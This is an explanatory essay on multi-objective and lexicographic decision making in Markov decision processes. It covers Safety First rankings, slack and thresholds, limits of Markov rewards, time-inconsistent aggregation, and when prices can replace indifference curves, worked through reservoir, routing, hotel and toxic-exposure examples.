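The symbol $\ge_{\text{lex}}$ means that two lists are ranked by the first entry in which they differ. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, explain that $n$ possible outcomes never require more than $n-1$ utilities. With infinitely many outcomes, the list of utilities may have to be infinite.

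Their geometric proof sketch represents each preference for gamble $A$ over gamble $B$ as an arrow, the difference between the two gambles' probabilities. By independence, these arrows form a cone, and some flat surface through its tip has every arrow either on one side or in the surface. The direction at right angles to the surface gives the first utility. Arrows in the surface are ties on that utility, so the argument repeats among them with one dimension fewer, until no arrows are left. Continuity would guarantee that the first utility accounted for every preference.

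One of their examples is an investor who fears bankruptcy. The first utility is 0 for ruin and 1 for anything else, and the second rises with wealth. This investor minimises the chance of ruin and, among equally safe gambles, maximises expected wealth. The economist John Chipman used a similar rule to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. His rule puts the chance of reaching some target wealth first. The ticket offers that chance, and the insurance protects the person if, as is likely, the ticket loses.

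Blume and colleagues also report the view that theorists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people's behaviour supports it. That is a reason to study preferences without continuity, but whether anyone should plan by them is a separate question.

### Safety first in a Markov decision process

Hausner's theorem does not say how many utilities a person needs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman give a condition under which the answer is two. They suppose that one outcome, $o^\dagger$, is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble:

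$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q\qquad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0\text{ and all safe }p,q.$$

This axiom is called *Safety First*. Suppose $o^\dagger$ is a crash, and the choice is between arriving late and a gamble that ends in either arriving on time or crashing. The gamble is worse than arriving late if the chance of a crash is above zero, and better if it is exactly zero. No crash probability makes the two options equally good, so continuity fails. Continuity is still assumed for gambles that cannot end in a crash.

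One gamble has a 2 per cent chance of a crash and another has a 5 per cent chance. Both include a 2 per cent chance of a crash, which cancels by independence. That leaves a safe gamble against one with some chance of a crash, so the gamble with the 2 per cent chance is better. If two gambles have the same chance of a crash, only their safe parts matter. The first utility is therefore minus the probability of a crash, and the second is an ordinary utility in which a crash counts as zero.

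To extend this to runs of many steps, they assume memorylessness, but allow for events, such as a crash, after which nothing matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the rest of the run is safe and $v$ the second utility of the rest. After a safe step with reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ that does not end the run, the two utilities are

$$u_1=-(1-p),\qquad u_2=p\,r+\gamma v .$$

Suppose a step earns 5, and the rest of the run is safe with probability 0.9 and worth 10 if safe. Then $v=9$, and without discounting $u_2=4.5+9=13.5$, which is 90 per cent of 15. The 5 already earned counts only if the run ends safely, because a crash is equally bad however much came before it. Earlier work usually added up each attribute separately and did not include this interaction.

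### Which properties of optimal policies survive

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that with ranked objectives, as in an ordinary MDP, some policy that neither randomises nor remembers the past is best from every starting state. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 for every attribute. It is also a planning method:

1. Solve the MDP for the first attribute alone.
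2. In each state, delete every action that is not among the best.
3. Solve the smaller MDP for the second attribute, and continue down the list.

All the policies left after the second step tie on the first attribute, so the planner can ignore it from then on.

The theorem does not quite cover Safety First, whose first utility has a discount factor of exactly 1 because a crash next year is as bad as a crash today. The proof is easy to extend to this case. Let $h(s)$ be the lowest achievable chance of a crash from state $s$, with $h=1$ after a crash. If every action keeps the expected value of $h$ unchanged, then the chance of having crashed by any later time cannot exceed the starting value of $h$. Every policy left after the second step is therefore as safe as possible, and the rest of the proof holds if the second utility is discounted.

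In a constrained MDP, the best action in a state can depend on the probability of starting there. In Szepesvári's example, the best policy randomises on the left, but if the chance of starting there fell from 0.75 to 0.5, the best policy would always move right. A planner that gave the second reward top priority would never move from the left, whatever the starting probabilities. The paper attributes this difference to independence, which rankings satisfy but constraints violate. A ranking also always yields a best policy in these finite problems, whereas a limit of zero risk rules out every policy if none is perfectly safe.

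For one known process, though, a single reward can often produce the same policy as a ranking, as the paper acknowledges. If the reservoir operator ranks irrigation above power, the best policy averages 0 units of power and 8 of irrigation. An ordinary planner finds the same policy if the reward for a unit of irrigation is more than three times the reward for a unit of power. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight always exists. But how large it must be depends on the process, so a designer who does not know the process in advance cannot be sure that any particular weight is large enough.

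### A one-in-a-billion risk

Suppose one route is an hour slower than another and lowers the chance of a fatal crash by one in a billion. A planner that ranks safety first must take the slower route. Over a billion trips, this would prevent one fatal crash on average and add a billion hours of travel, which is more than 1,400 lifetimes of 80 years. The planner would make the same choice if the delay were a week. Few people who say that safety comes first would accept this, and most of them take small risks every day to save time.

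Strict ranking is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can estimate the risk of a journey to one part in a billion and errors in the estimates would often decide the route. The planner would consider time only when routes tied exactly on risk, which would be rare. A program that learns from experience also has trouble telling a tie from a near-tie. Xue et al. (2025), in *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, prove upper bounds on how far such a program falls short while learning, and the bounds are looser for lower-ranked objectives. If their measure of conflict between objectives equals 2, the bound for the third objective is seven times the bound for the first.

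*Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that goals nobody would trade may be uncommon in practice. It suggests that strict ranking could be used to keep an AI system confined to a test environment. Strict ranking is most plausible when several options carry no risk, as when a robot can reach its target by various paths outside a danger zone. Ties on the first attribute are then common, and the second attribute determines the choice among the tied options.

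### Slack and thresholds

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, agree that a strict order can be too rigid. They add *slack*, an amount $\delta$ by which the first attribute may fall short of its best value to improve the second. In each state, their method keeps every action whose value on the first attribute is within $\eta$ of the best, then chooses among them by the second attribute. A shortfall of $\eta$ at every step adds up to at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so setting $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$ keeps the total within $\delta$.

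They test this on road maps of ten American cities with a car that can drive itself on main roads. When the driver is alert, the planner puts journey time first, with 10 seconds of slack. When the driver is tired, it puts avoiding fatigue first. Near Boston Common, the resulting policy takes direct roads for an alert driver and longer routes where the car can drive itself for a tired one. Planning took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as with a weighted sum. They also construct a small example in which no fixed weights reproduce a ranking that changes between states. When the ranking changes between states, their guarantee that the method converges needs an extra assumption about which states settle first.

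The rule for $\eta$ is very cautious. With $\gamma=0.99$, a total slack of 10 seconds allows only 0.1 seconds at each junction, so the planner rejects a single 5-second detour even if the rest of the route uses no slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, note that such local limits can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. They apply the slack to the whole journey instead, which turns the task into a series of constrained MDPs.

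With slack, randomising becomes useful again. In their example, one path has costs of (0, 1) and the other (1, 0), the first cost ranks higher, and the slack is 0.3. A deterministic planner has to take the first path, with a second cost of 1. A planner that takes the other path 30 per cent of the time lowers the second cost to 0.7 on average. Similarly, if irrigation comes first at the reservoir with a slack of 3 units, the operator needs an average of at least 5, and the best policy is the same even mixture that the legal requirement produced. Slack answers the one-in-a-billion objection, but the planner loses the simple policies that strict ranking preserved.

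It can also make a choice depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose a driver allows 10 minutes of slack on time and then minimises fatigue.

| Route | Minutes | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 28 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 9 |

If only A and B are open, the driver takes B. When C opens, the limit falls from 30 minutes to 25, which rules out B, so the driver takes A.

A fixed threshold avoids this. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats all values above a threshold as equal and moves on to the next objective. An authority could count every route with a crash risk below one in a million as safe enough, and choose the fastest. But then no time saving can justify a risk just above one in a million, and any extra safety below that level counts only as a last tie-breaker. If the authority prefers a gradual change, it is willing to trade safety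 for time, and a curved utility function describes its preferences better.

The top-ranked objective can be a maximum instead of a total. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks the largest single cost of a run first and ordinary totals after it. The planner then has to include the largest cost so far in the state, even while it optimizes the totals.

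### Goods that cannot be compared

A council member who refuses to put a price on a scenic view may mean that the view always comes first. That ranking is complete, so it settles every choice. But the member may instead not know how to compare the landscape with shorter journeys. In that case, the member's preferences violate the completeness axiom rather than the continuity axiom.

Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. A small improvement to one option helps distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose someone prefers neither a career in surgery nor one in music. If the two were equally good, an extra €100 a year for the surgeon would make surgery the better choice, but many people would still not prefer it. Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", which is different from being equally good.

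Robert Aumann published a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. If preferences satisfy a weak form of continuity, there is still a utility function that gives $A$ a higher number than $B$ whenever the person prefers $A$. However, $A$ may also have the higher number when the person has no preference between the two.

At the reservoir, suppose the council can say only that a unit of irrigation is worth between 0.8 and 1.5 units of power, and it prefers one policy to another only if that policy is better at every rate in that range. The policy that averages 7 units of power and 3 of irrigation, written (7, 3), then beats (9, 0), and (3, 7) beats (0, 8). The council has no preference between (7, 3) and (3, 7), because the first is better at rates below 1 and the second at rates above 1. A planner can return both, along with their mixtures. This set resembles the menu for a user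 whose weights are unknown, except that further questions would not shorten it, because the council has no more precise rate to reveal.

The planner can also pick one rate from the range, such as 1.2, and solve an ordinary MDP. Aumann's result shows that the council does not prefer any other policy to the one this finds, (3,7). The choice of 1.2 is still arbitrary, and the planner should report it so that nobody mistakes it for the council's judgement.

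The planner has to keep to whatever rate it picks. Someone who accepts every swap between incomparable options could swap the surgical career with the extra €100 for the musical one, then swap that for the surgical career without the €100. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they leave the person €100 a year worse off. A planner that chooses separately at each step can make the same mistake, unless it commits to a whole policy at the start or keeps a record of the options it has already given up.

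## Do preferences over outcomes add up over time?

If a planner adds up one reward per step on the ordinary states, what happened on Monday cannot change how much Tuesday's reward is worth. Many goals do not work this way, which is where the views begin to disagree.

### What additivity demands

Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to turn the same way at both. Write $V(LR)$ for the total reward for turning left and then right. If the reward for each turn depends only on the junction and the direction, then

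$$V(LL)+V(RR)=V(LR)+V(RL),$$

because each side contains all four possible rewards once. The two routes the owner wants therefore cannot both score higher than the two the owner doesn't want. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 proof, by Abel and others, that Markov rewards cannot express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

The same equation applies to gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides someone's pay for two years. An all-or-nothing contract pays €40,000 in both years on heads and €20,000 in both on tails. A balanced contract pays €40,000 and then €20,000 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Under either contract, the two salaries are equally likely in each year. Someone whose utility is a sum over years must therefore be indifferent between the contracts, however curved their utility for each year's pay and however much they discount the second year. This is the test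 for additive independence, with years in place of attributes.

Defining utility over the whole outcome allows a preference between the two contracts. If utility is the square root of total pay, the balanced contract has a utility of $\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx 245$, and the all-or-nothing contract has a utility of about 241.

### One Markov reward means a weighted sum

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can replace a criterion involving several attributes only if a weighted sum of the original rewards, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, can too. The criterion may be any rule that ranks policies by the average totals of those rewards, $J_1,\dots,J_k$. The replacement must rank all policies the same way as the criterion, with the same states and discount factor.

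Every average total is a linear function of the state-action frequencies, and the proof relies on this. Suppose some reward $R$ reproduces the ranking.

1. Two policies with the same $J_1,\dots,J_k$ tie under the criterion, so they must also have the same average total of $R$.
2. Any change in the frequencies that leaves every $J_i$ alone therefore leaves the average total of $R$ alone. This covers every direction in which the frequencies can vary, because a small enough step in any such direction, from a policy that uses every action, leads to another achievable policy.
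3. A linear function that stays constant whenever $k$ other linear functions do is a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking.

In a graph of average totals for two attributes, the indifference curves must therefore be parallel straight lines.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace members with attributes and outcomes with runs. Their theorem needs its own proof because an MDP may have infinitely many runs, and because policies can produce only some of the lotteries over runs.

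The theorem rules out several familiar criteria, except in special cases.

| Criterion | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | By the lowest average total | The same attribute is always lowest |
| Target count | By the number of attributes that reach a target | Every policy reaches the same number of targets |
| Constraint | By one attribute, once another reaches its target | The target makes no difference, or both attributes rank policies alike |
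| Strict ranking | By one attribute, with the next as a tie-breaker | The later attributes are constant, or rank policies in the same or the opposite order |

In the reservoir example, two of the policies average (7,3) and (3,7) for power and irrigation, and an even mixture of them averages (5,5). With a target of 5 for each attribute, the mixture reaches both targets, while each policy alone reaches only one. The mixture also beats both policies under maximin, and under the rule that irrigation must reach 5 before power counts. Under any single reward, the value of a mixture lies between the values of the policies it combines, so the mixture cannot rank above both.

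Skalse and Abate answer the objection that a planner needs only the best policy by arguing that programs rarely find it in a complex problem, and a reward that misranks the other policies may lead them to a bad one. The objection is partly right for strict rankings, since a large enough weight often picks out the right policy in a known process. It doesn't apply to the reservoir mixture, because no single reward can make that mixture the only best policy.

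Skalse and Abate also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make a planner risk-averse by finding a new reward, on the same states, whose return is the logarithm of the old return.

### Objectives with different discount factors

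Even a plain sum of two objectives can fail to be additive over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day's work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives with equal weights gives the following values.

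| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice. If they weigh work and play equally again, they will put off work for another day and end up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

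The original plan gives work on day $t$ a weight of $0.9^t$ and play a weight of $0.5^t$.

| Day | Weight on work | Weight on play | Value of working | Value of playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.063 |

After three days, the initially equal weights have become 0.729 and 0.125, so the plan calls for work. But someone who started over that day with equal weights would compare 0.3 with 0.5 and choose to play.

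Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the objectives have different discount factors, combined preferences that depend only on the current state cannot meet all four of these conditions: they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every objective affects them, they rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences.

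The heart of the proof is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is $w_1V_1+w_2V_2$. Take two policies that differ only after the next step, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences in their value from then on. If the combination has its own discount factor $\gamma$, then

$$w_1\gamma_1D_1+w_2\gamma_2D_2=\gamma\,(w_1D_1+w_2D_2).$$

A pair of policies with $D_2=0$ forces $\gamma$ to equal $\gamma_1$, and a pair with $D_1=0$ forces it to equal $\gamma_2$.

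The planner can avoid this problem by letting the weights depend on history, multiplying each one by its objective's discount factor at every step. It then has to store one extra number per objective. If the discount factors are constant, it only has to count steps.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that the problem arises even between people who receive identical rewards. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them \$3 million a year. Renovating it costs each of them \$1 million and a year's income, after which each earns \$6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

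| Years before renovating | Alice (\$ million) | Bob (\$ million) | Total (\$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait two years. The hotel is in the same state in each of those years, so a policy that ignores the date cannot follow this plan. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year gives 13.67, which is better than either fixed choice but worse than waiting two years. (The paper assigns the 1/4 to waiting, which would give only 13.25.)

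Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, conclude that when people differ in patience, any efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless it follows only one person's preferences. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this result assumes the group must apply the same preferences at every date. If the weights instead shift as in the table for work and play, the group never wants to abandon its plan.

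To stay consistent, however, the group must let its preferences on the first day determine everything that follows. That seems fair for two partners who signed a contract, since both agreed to the plan, but it is harder to defend across generations. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old weights fade gradually. In one variant of the example, a slow fade lets later preferences take over after about 50 days and lowers the plan's value, judged by the first day's preferences, only from 3.200 to 3.198.

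### The toxic-exposure roster

In the workplace example from Mertens and colleagues, an employer assigns three workers each day for 30 days to three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise, and never falls below zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are as follows:

| Worker | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
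|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Utility follows an S-shaped curve for each worker. For a daily dose $d$ and a monthly dose $D$, it is

$$u_{\text{day}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.5(d-25)}},\qquad u_{\text{month}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.02(D-400)}} .$$

Each curve is close to 1 well below its limit (25 a day or 400 a month), one half at the limit, and close to 0 well above it. The employer adds up the three workers' utilities. Per-step utility uses the daily curve. Whole-outcome utility applies the monthly curve to each month's doses, and average-outcome utility applies it to the average monthly doses. The combined objective multiplies all three scores. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning program for each objective.

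| Objective | Roster learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step utility | Workers stay on the tasks that suit their skill | Daily doses are low, but worker 1 receives about 525 a month |
| Whole-outcome utility | All three workers switch tasks | Monthly doses are near 400, and some daily doses exceed 25 |
| Average-outcome utility | Workers 1 and 2 rotate, and worker 3 bears the excess | Workers 1 and 2 stay below 400, and worker 3 is far above it |
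| Combined | Worker 3 does task 1 even more often | Workers 1 and 2 are protected at worker 3's expense |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that planners need methods that handle all timescales together. They also take the sacrifice of worker 3 as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection.

No roster can keep all three workers' average doses within the monthly limit of 400. Dividing each worker's dose by one minus their skill gives the toxicity of their task, and the three toxicities add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If each worker received exactly 400, the same calculation would give only $1{,}600+1{,}000+500=3{,}100$, so at least one worker must average more than 400.

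The contrast between whole-outcome and average-outcome utility is also doubtful. Without noise, the most even roster gives every worker a monthly dose of about 406 and scores about 1.4, while keeping worker 3 on task 1 all month and alternating the others scores about 1.97. Noise over a month is too small to close that gap, so whole-outcome utility should also favour sacrificing worker 3, and the balanced roster probably comes from the learning program. Once a worker's monthly dose is well above 400, the utility curve is so flat that further exposure hardly lowers the score, so a planner that adds up the workers' utilities gives one of them all the worst shifts. Considering more timescales would not correct that, but a curve that kept falling might.

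### Putting the history into the state

Defenders of the single reward can answer most of these examples by adding the relevant history to the state. The robot can store its last turn, the hotel's owners can count the years, and the employer can record each worker's dose so far. The employer's daily reward could then be the daily utility plus the change in monthly utility. An ordinary planner can maximise this sum, which covers both kinds of harm. The same method works for long-term harm if it depends on each worker's own lifetime dose, which is another running total.

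The reply shows that a suitable reward exists for anyone whose preferences over whole histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Skalse and Abate accept that a reward can express any transformation of the return if each state records how the process reached it, but their theorems concern rewards on a fixed set of states.

The state can become very large. Recording three workers' monthly doses in increments of 10, up to 1,000, gives about a million combinations for each day of the month. Counting time steps adds far fewer states, but the count can still get high. Bahmani and colleagues give an example with nearly equal discount factors, 10/19 and 11/21, where the best action in one state does not change until more than 760 steps have passed.

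To write the employer's reward, a designer also needs both dose curves and a view on how to weigh one worker against another, which amounts to a multi-attribute utility function. The single reward makes this information convenient to compute with, but the designer still has to gather it. Skalse and Abate raise a related difficulty with instructions such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known process, the designer can penalise every state from which there is no way back. But the designer must first find all those states, and the list may be wrong for another process.

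### What evidence would decide the matter

Experiments can test additivity with choices like the one between the two pay contracts. In *Intertemporal utility and correlation aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) found that people dislike gambles that group good years together and bad years together, and concluded that additive utility does not describe their preferences. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* reports the same aversion on average, for both positively and negatively correlated outcomes, using a method that assumes no particular utility function. According to *Dynamic Programming* (2024), experiments and observed behaviour have contradicted additive utility over time in many settings.

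Results about income are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who can save and borrow should prefer the balanced contract even if their utility is a sum over years, because it guarantees €60,000 to spread over the two years. A cleaner test would use things people can't store, such as pain, sleep or exposure to a toxin. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) suggests the aversion may come from how people shift their attention between dates. If so, people might not want a planner to act on it.

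Purchases can also test whether preferences add up over time. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) gives an exact condition for purchases to fit additive utility without discounting. It implies that a person should never buy more on a date when the price is higher. For the roster, medical data would be more useful than purchases or interviews. Per-step utility is enough if harm depends only on each day's peak dose, but the planner has to track the month's total dose if harm depends on that.

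For groups, the useful question is whether people still endorse the original plan when asked again later. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of people choosing for others favoured the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. But their definition of consistency requires preferences that do not depend on the date, so a planner whose weights shift as Millner and Heal recommend would not count as consistent.

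None of these findings would rule out a single reward on a larger state. That would take a firm violation of independence, such as strictly preferring a coin toss between two equally good options to either option itself. An employer who must assign one dangerous shift to one of two equally skilled workers might well prefer a coin toss to naming either of them. A defender of the single reward can answer that a fair toss is part of the history and can be rewarded too. The employer's preference then satisfies the axioms, but only because the designer knew that fairness mattered and added it to the state.

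## When can prices replace indifference curves?

A price is a single exchange rate, while the slope of an indifference curve usually changes from point to point. If a planner could replace the curve with the right price for each attribute, it would have a single reward at each step and could solve an ordinary MDP. Whether this works depends on the shape of the set of achievable outcomes, and on whether the user cares about the average outcome or the outcome of each run.

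### Where the curve touches the frontier

In one of CORE Econ's examples, Karim, the worker who values both free time and money, earns €30 an hour. The best combinations of the two that he can reach lie on a straight line, the *feasible frontier*, which runs from 8 hours of free time and €480 to 24 hours of free time and no money. The line's slope is the opportunity cost of an hour of free time, €30.

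At 12 hours of free time and €360, Karim's indifference curve is steeper than the frontier. Another hour of free time costs him €30 and he would give up more than that, so he should work less. At 21 hours and €90, the curve is flatter than the frontier, so he should work more. In CORE Econ's diagram, his best point is 17 hours and €210, where the highest curve he can reach touches the frontier without crossing it. His marginal rate of substitution and his opportunity cost are both €30 per hour there.

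Suppose a planner now discards the indifference curves and values each free hour at €30. The point (17, 210) scores 17 × 30 + 210 = 720, and nothing achievable scores higher. But every other point on the frontier also scores 720, including 24 free hours and no money. The price is correct, but it gives Karim no reason to choose 17 free hours over any other number. If each extra hour of work paid less than the last, the frontier would bend, and only one point would have the highest score.

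The frontier of average totals in a finite MDP consists of corners and flat edges (or faces, with more than two attributes). Suitable prices can make a corner the only optimum, but any prices that make a point inside an edge or face optimal make every other point on it equally good.

### From marginal utilities to weights

Suppose the user has average-outcome utility $u$, and the planner may randomise. Let $\mathbf v^*$ be the average totals of the best policy, and let $\mathbf w=\nabla u(\mathbf v^*)$ be the list of marginal utilities at that point. Let $\mathbf v$ be the average totals of any other policy. Using the other policy with a small probability $\varepsilon$ changes utility by approximately

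$$\varepsilon\,\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf v-\mathbf v^*).$$

If this were positive, the mixture would beat the best policy for a small enough $\varepsilon$, which is impossible. Therefore

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v\le\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v^*\quad\text{for every achievable }\mathbf v.$$

Each side is the expected total of the scalar reward $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r_t$, so the policy that maximises utility is also optimal in an ordinary MDP whose prices are the marginal utilities.

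This argument needs randomisation but not concavity. Concavity gives the converse, because a concave function never rises above its tangent plane:

$$u(\mathbf v)\le u(\mathbf v^*)+\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf v-\mathbf v^*).$$

When utility is concave, if a policy is best at the prices calculated from its own average totals, no other policy has higher utility. A planner can therefore check a proposed policy by solving one ordinary MDP at those prices. The check can fail when utility is not concave. For example, suppose $u=x^2+y^2$ and three actions yield (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9). An even mixture of the first and third actions averages (5,5), so the prices are equal and the mixture passes the check. But its utility is only 50, while the first action alone has utility 82.

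Prices are most useful when the best point is a corner. The useful reservoir policies have average power and irrigation $(J_1,J_2)$ of (9,0), (7,3), (3,7) and (0,8). An operator with utility $3\log J_1+\log J_2$ should choose (7,3), where the marginal utilities are 3/7 and 1/3, a ratio of 9 to 7. With weights of 9 and 7, the four policies score 81, 84, 76 and 56, so (7,3) has the highest weighted sum, with no tie. The same policy wins at any price of power between 1 and 1.5 units of irrigation, so the operator's estimate of the price can be somewhat wrong.

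A single policy can remain the best choice over a wide range of prices. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* studies a sensor that reports on a moving machine over an unreliable radio link. Sending more often reduces the receiver's error but uses more energy, and the slope of the frontier is the reduction in error per extra transmission. In the paper's numerical example, one policy is best at every price per transmission from 108.7 to 178.1.

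Supporting weights also exist for users who have not stated a utility function. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives them by taking a Pareto-optimal set of average totals and maximising the sum of the attributes without letting any fall below its current level. Only the original totals satisfy that condition. The weights $1+\mu_i$ support these totals, where $\mu_i$ is the multiplier on the limit for attribute $i$.

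### A price is right at only one point

The planner can calculate the marginal utilities at the best point only if it knows where that point is, and using prices from another point can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a person with $u=xy$ holds (5,5) and can swap any amount of the first attribute for 1.2 times as much of the second. At (5,5) a unit of each attribute is worth the same, so swapping 4 units looks like a gain of 0.8. But it would leave the person with (1, 9.8) and reduce utility from 25 to 9.8. The best swap is only about 0.42 units, which leads to roughly (4.58, 5.5). At that point a unit of the first attribute is worth 1.2 units of the second, so swapping more would not increase utility.

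Prices can also depend on the rewards already collected in a run. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which utility is the smaller of two attribute totals and the decision maker chooses between rewards of (4,4) and (0,5). With (5,0) already collected, only the second attribute is scarce, so (0,5) is better. It raises the smaller total to 5, while (4,4) would raise it to 4. With (3,3) already collected, (4,4) is better because it raises the smaller total to 7, while (0,5) would leave it at 3. Fixed prices would favour the same action in both cases.

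### Prices can leave a tie

With utility $\log x+\log y$ and the three actions from before, the best average totals are (5,5). Both marginal utilities there are 1/5, and with these as prices the actions score 2, 1.6 and 2. The prices correctly rule out the second action, but the first, the third and every mixture of the two tie, although only the equal mixture gives (5,5).

Prices cannot single out the best policy when that policy has to randomise. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that with only one objective, randomising never improves on the best single action, so a mixture can be best only if all its actions tie. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some objectives, no fixed reward has exactly the same set of best policies. One such objective is to spread visits over states and actions as evenly as possible. Every fixed reward has a deterministic best policy, but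 a deterministic policy may be unable to spread its visits evenly.

The same prices can correspond to different mixtures of actions. If the decision maker in the three-action example starts with (2,0), the best average totals are (6,6) and the prices are still equal, but the probability of the first action falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

The planner therefore also needs the indifference curve to determine the mixture. The prices restrict the totals to the line $x+y=10$. The slope of the indifference curve, $y/x$, equals 1 only where $x=y$, which leaves (5,5). *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) uses a similar pair of lines. In one of its examples, the only supporting line at a point is $x+y=4$, so any strategies that average to that point must lie on that line, and the difference $x-y$ gives their positions along it.

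Another solution is to keep changing the prices. Zahavy and colleagues' method can recalculate them before each round from the average of all earlier rounds. If the first round uses the first action, the average is (9,1) and the prices are 1/9 and 1, which make the third action best. The average is then (5,5), and the first and third actions tie. If the planner picks the first action again, the second attribute becomes scarcer and the third action is best at the next prices. The average returns to (5,5) after every second round, although no single set of prices produces it.

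A penalty can also break the tie. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers two actions with rewards (1,4) and (3,1), again with logarithmic utility. The best policy takes the first action with probability 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The marginal utilities are then 6/11 and 4/11, and with these as weights both actions score 2. Like AETDICE, FairDICE penalises departures from recorded behaviour. If the recordings contain the first action 70 per cent of the time, one version of the penalised problem has a single solution, which takes that action 66 per cent of the time. A weighted sum with the right weights and the same penalty has the same solution. But the penalty has moved the solution from 58 per cent towards the 70 per cent in the recordings.

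Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, repeated the experiments and found that the theory largely held up, but that a coding error had stopped the weights from affecting the original robot-control results. With the error fixed, performance depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, and they found no clear pattern for choosing that strength.

A planner that has found the right mixture of two policies must still convert the share of time for each into a probability of choosing it. If the policies differ in only one state, the planner can choose between them at random at each visit to that state. Suppose the first policy returns there every 2 steps on average and the second every 4. To spend half the time on each, the planner must pick the first with probability 2/3, because its cycles are half as long.

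### Choices that no price supports

If the planner cannot randomise, the best choice may have no supporting price at all. Someone whose utility is the product should choose (4,4) over (9,1) and (1,9). But with a weight of $w$ on the first attribute and $1-w$ on the second, (4,4) matches the other two only if

$$1+8w\le4\quad\text{and}\quad 9-8w\le4 .$$

The first condition requires $w$ to be at most 3/8 and the second requires it to be at least 5/8, so no weight satisfies both. The argument from marginal utilities does not apply here because it relied on mixing a little of another policy into the best one. The point (4,4) lies below the line joining the other two points. If the second action yielded (5.1,5.1) instead, weights between 0.4875 and 0.5125 would make it optimal.

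Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If its yields are low enough, no pair of mineral prices would make it the most valuable site.

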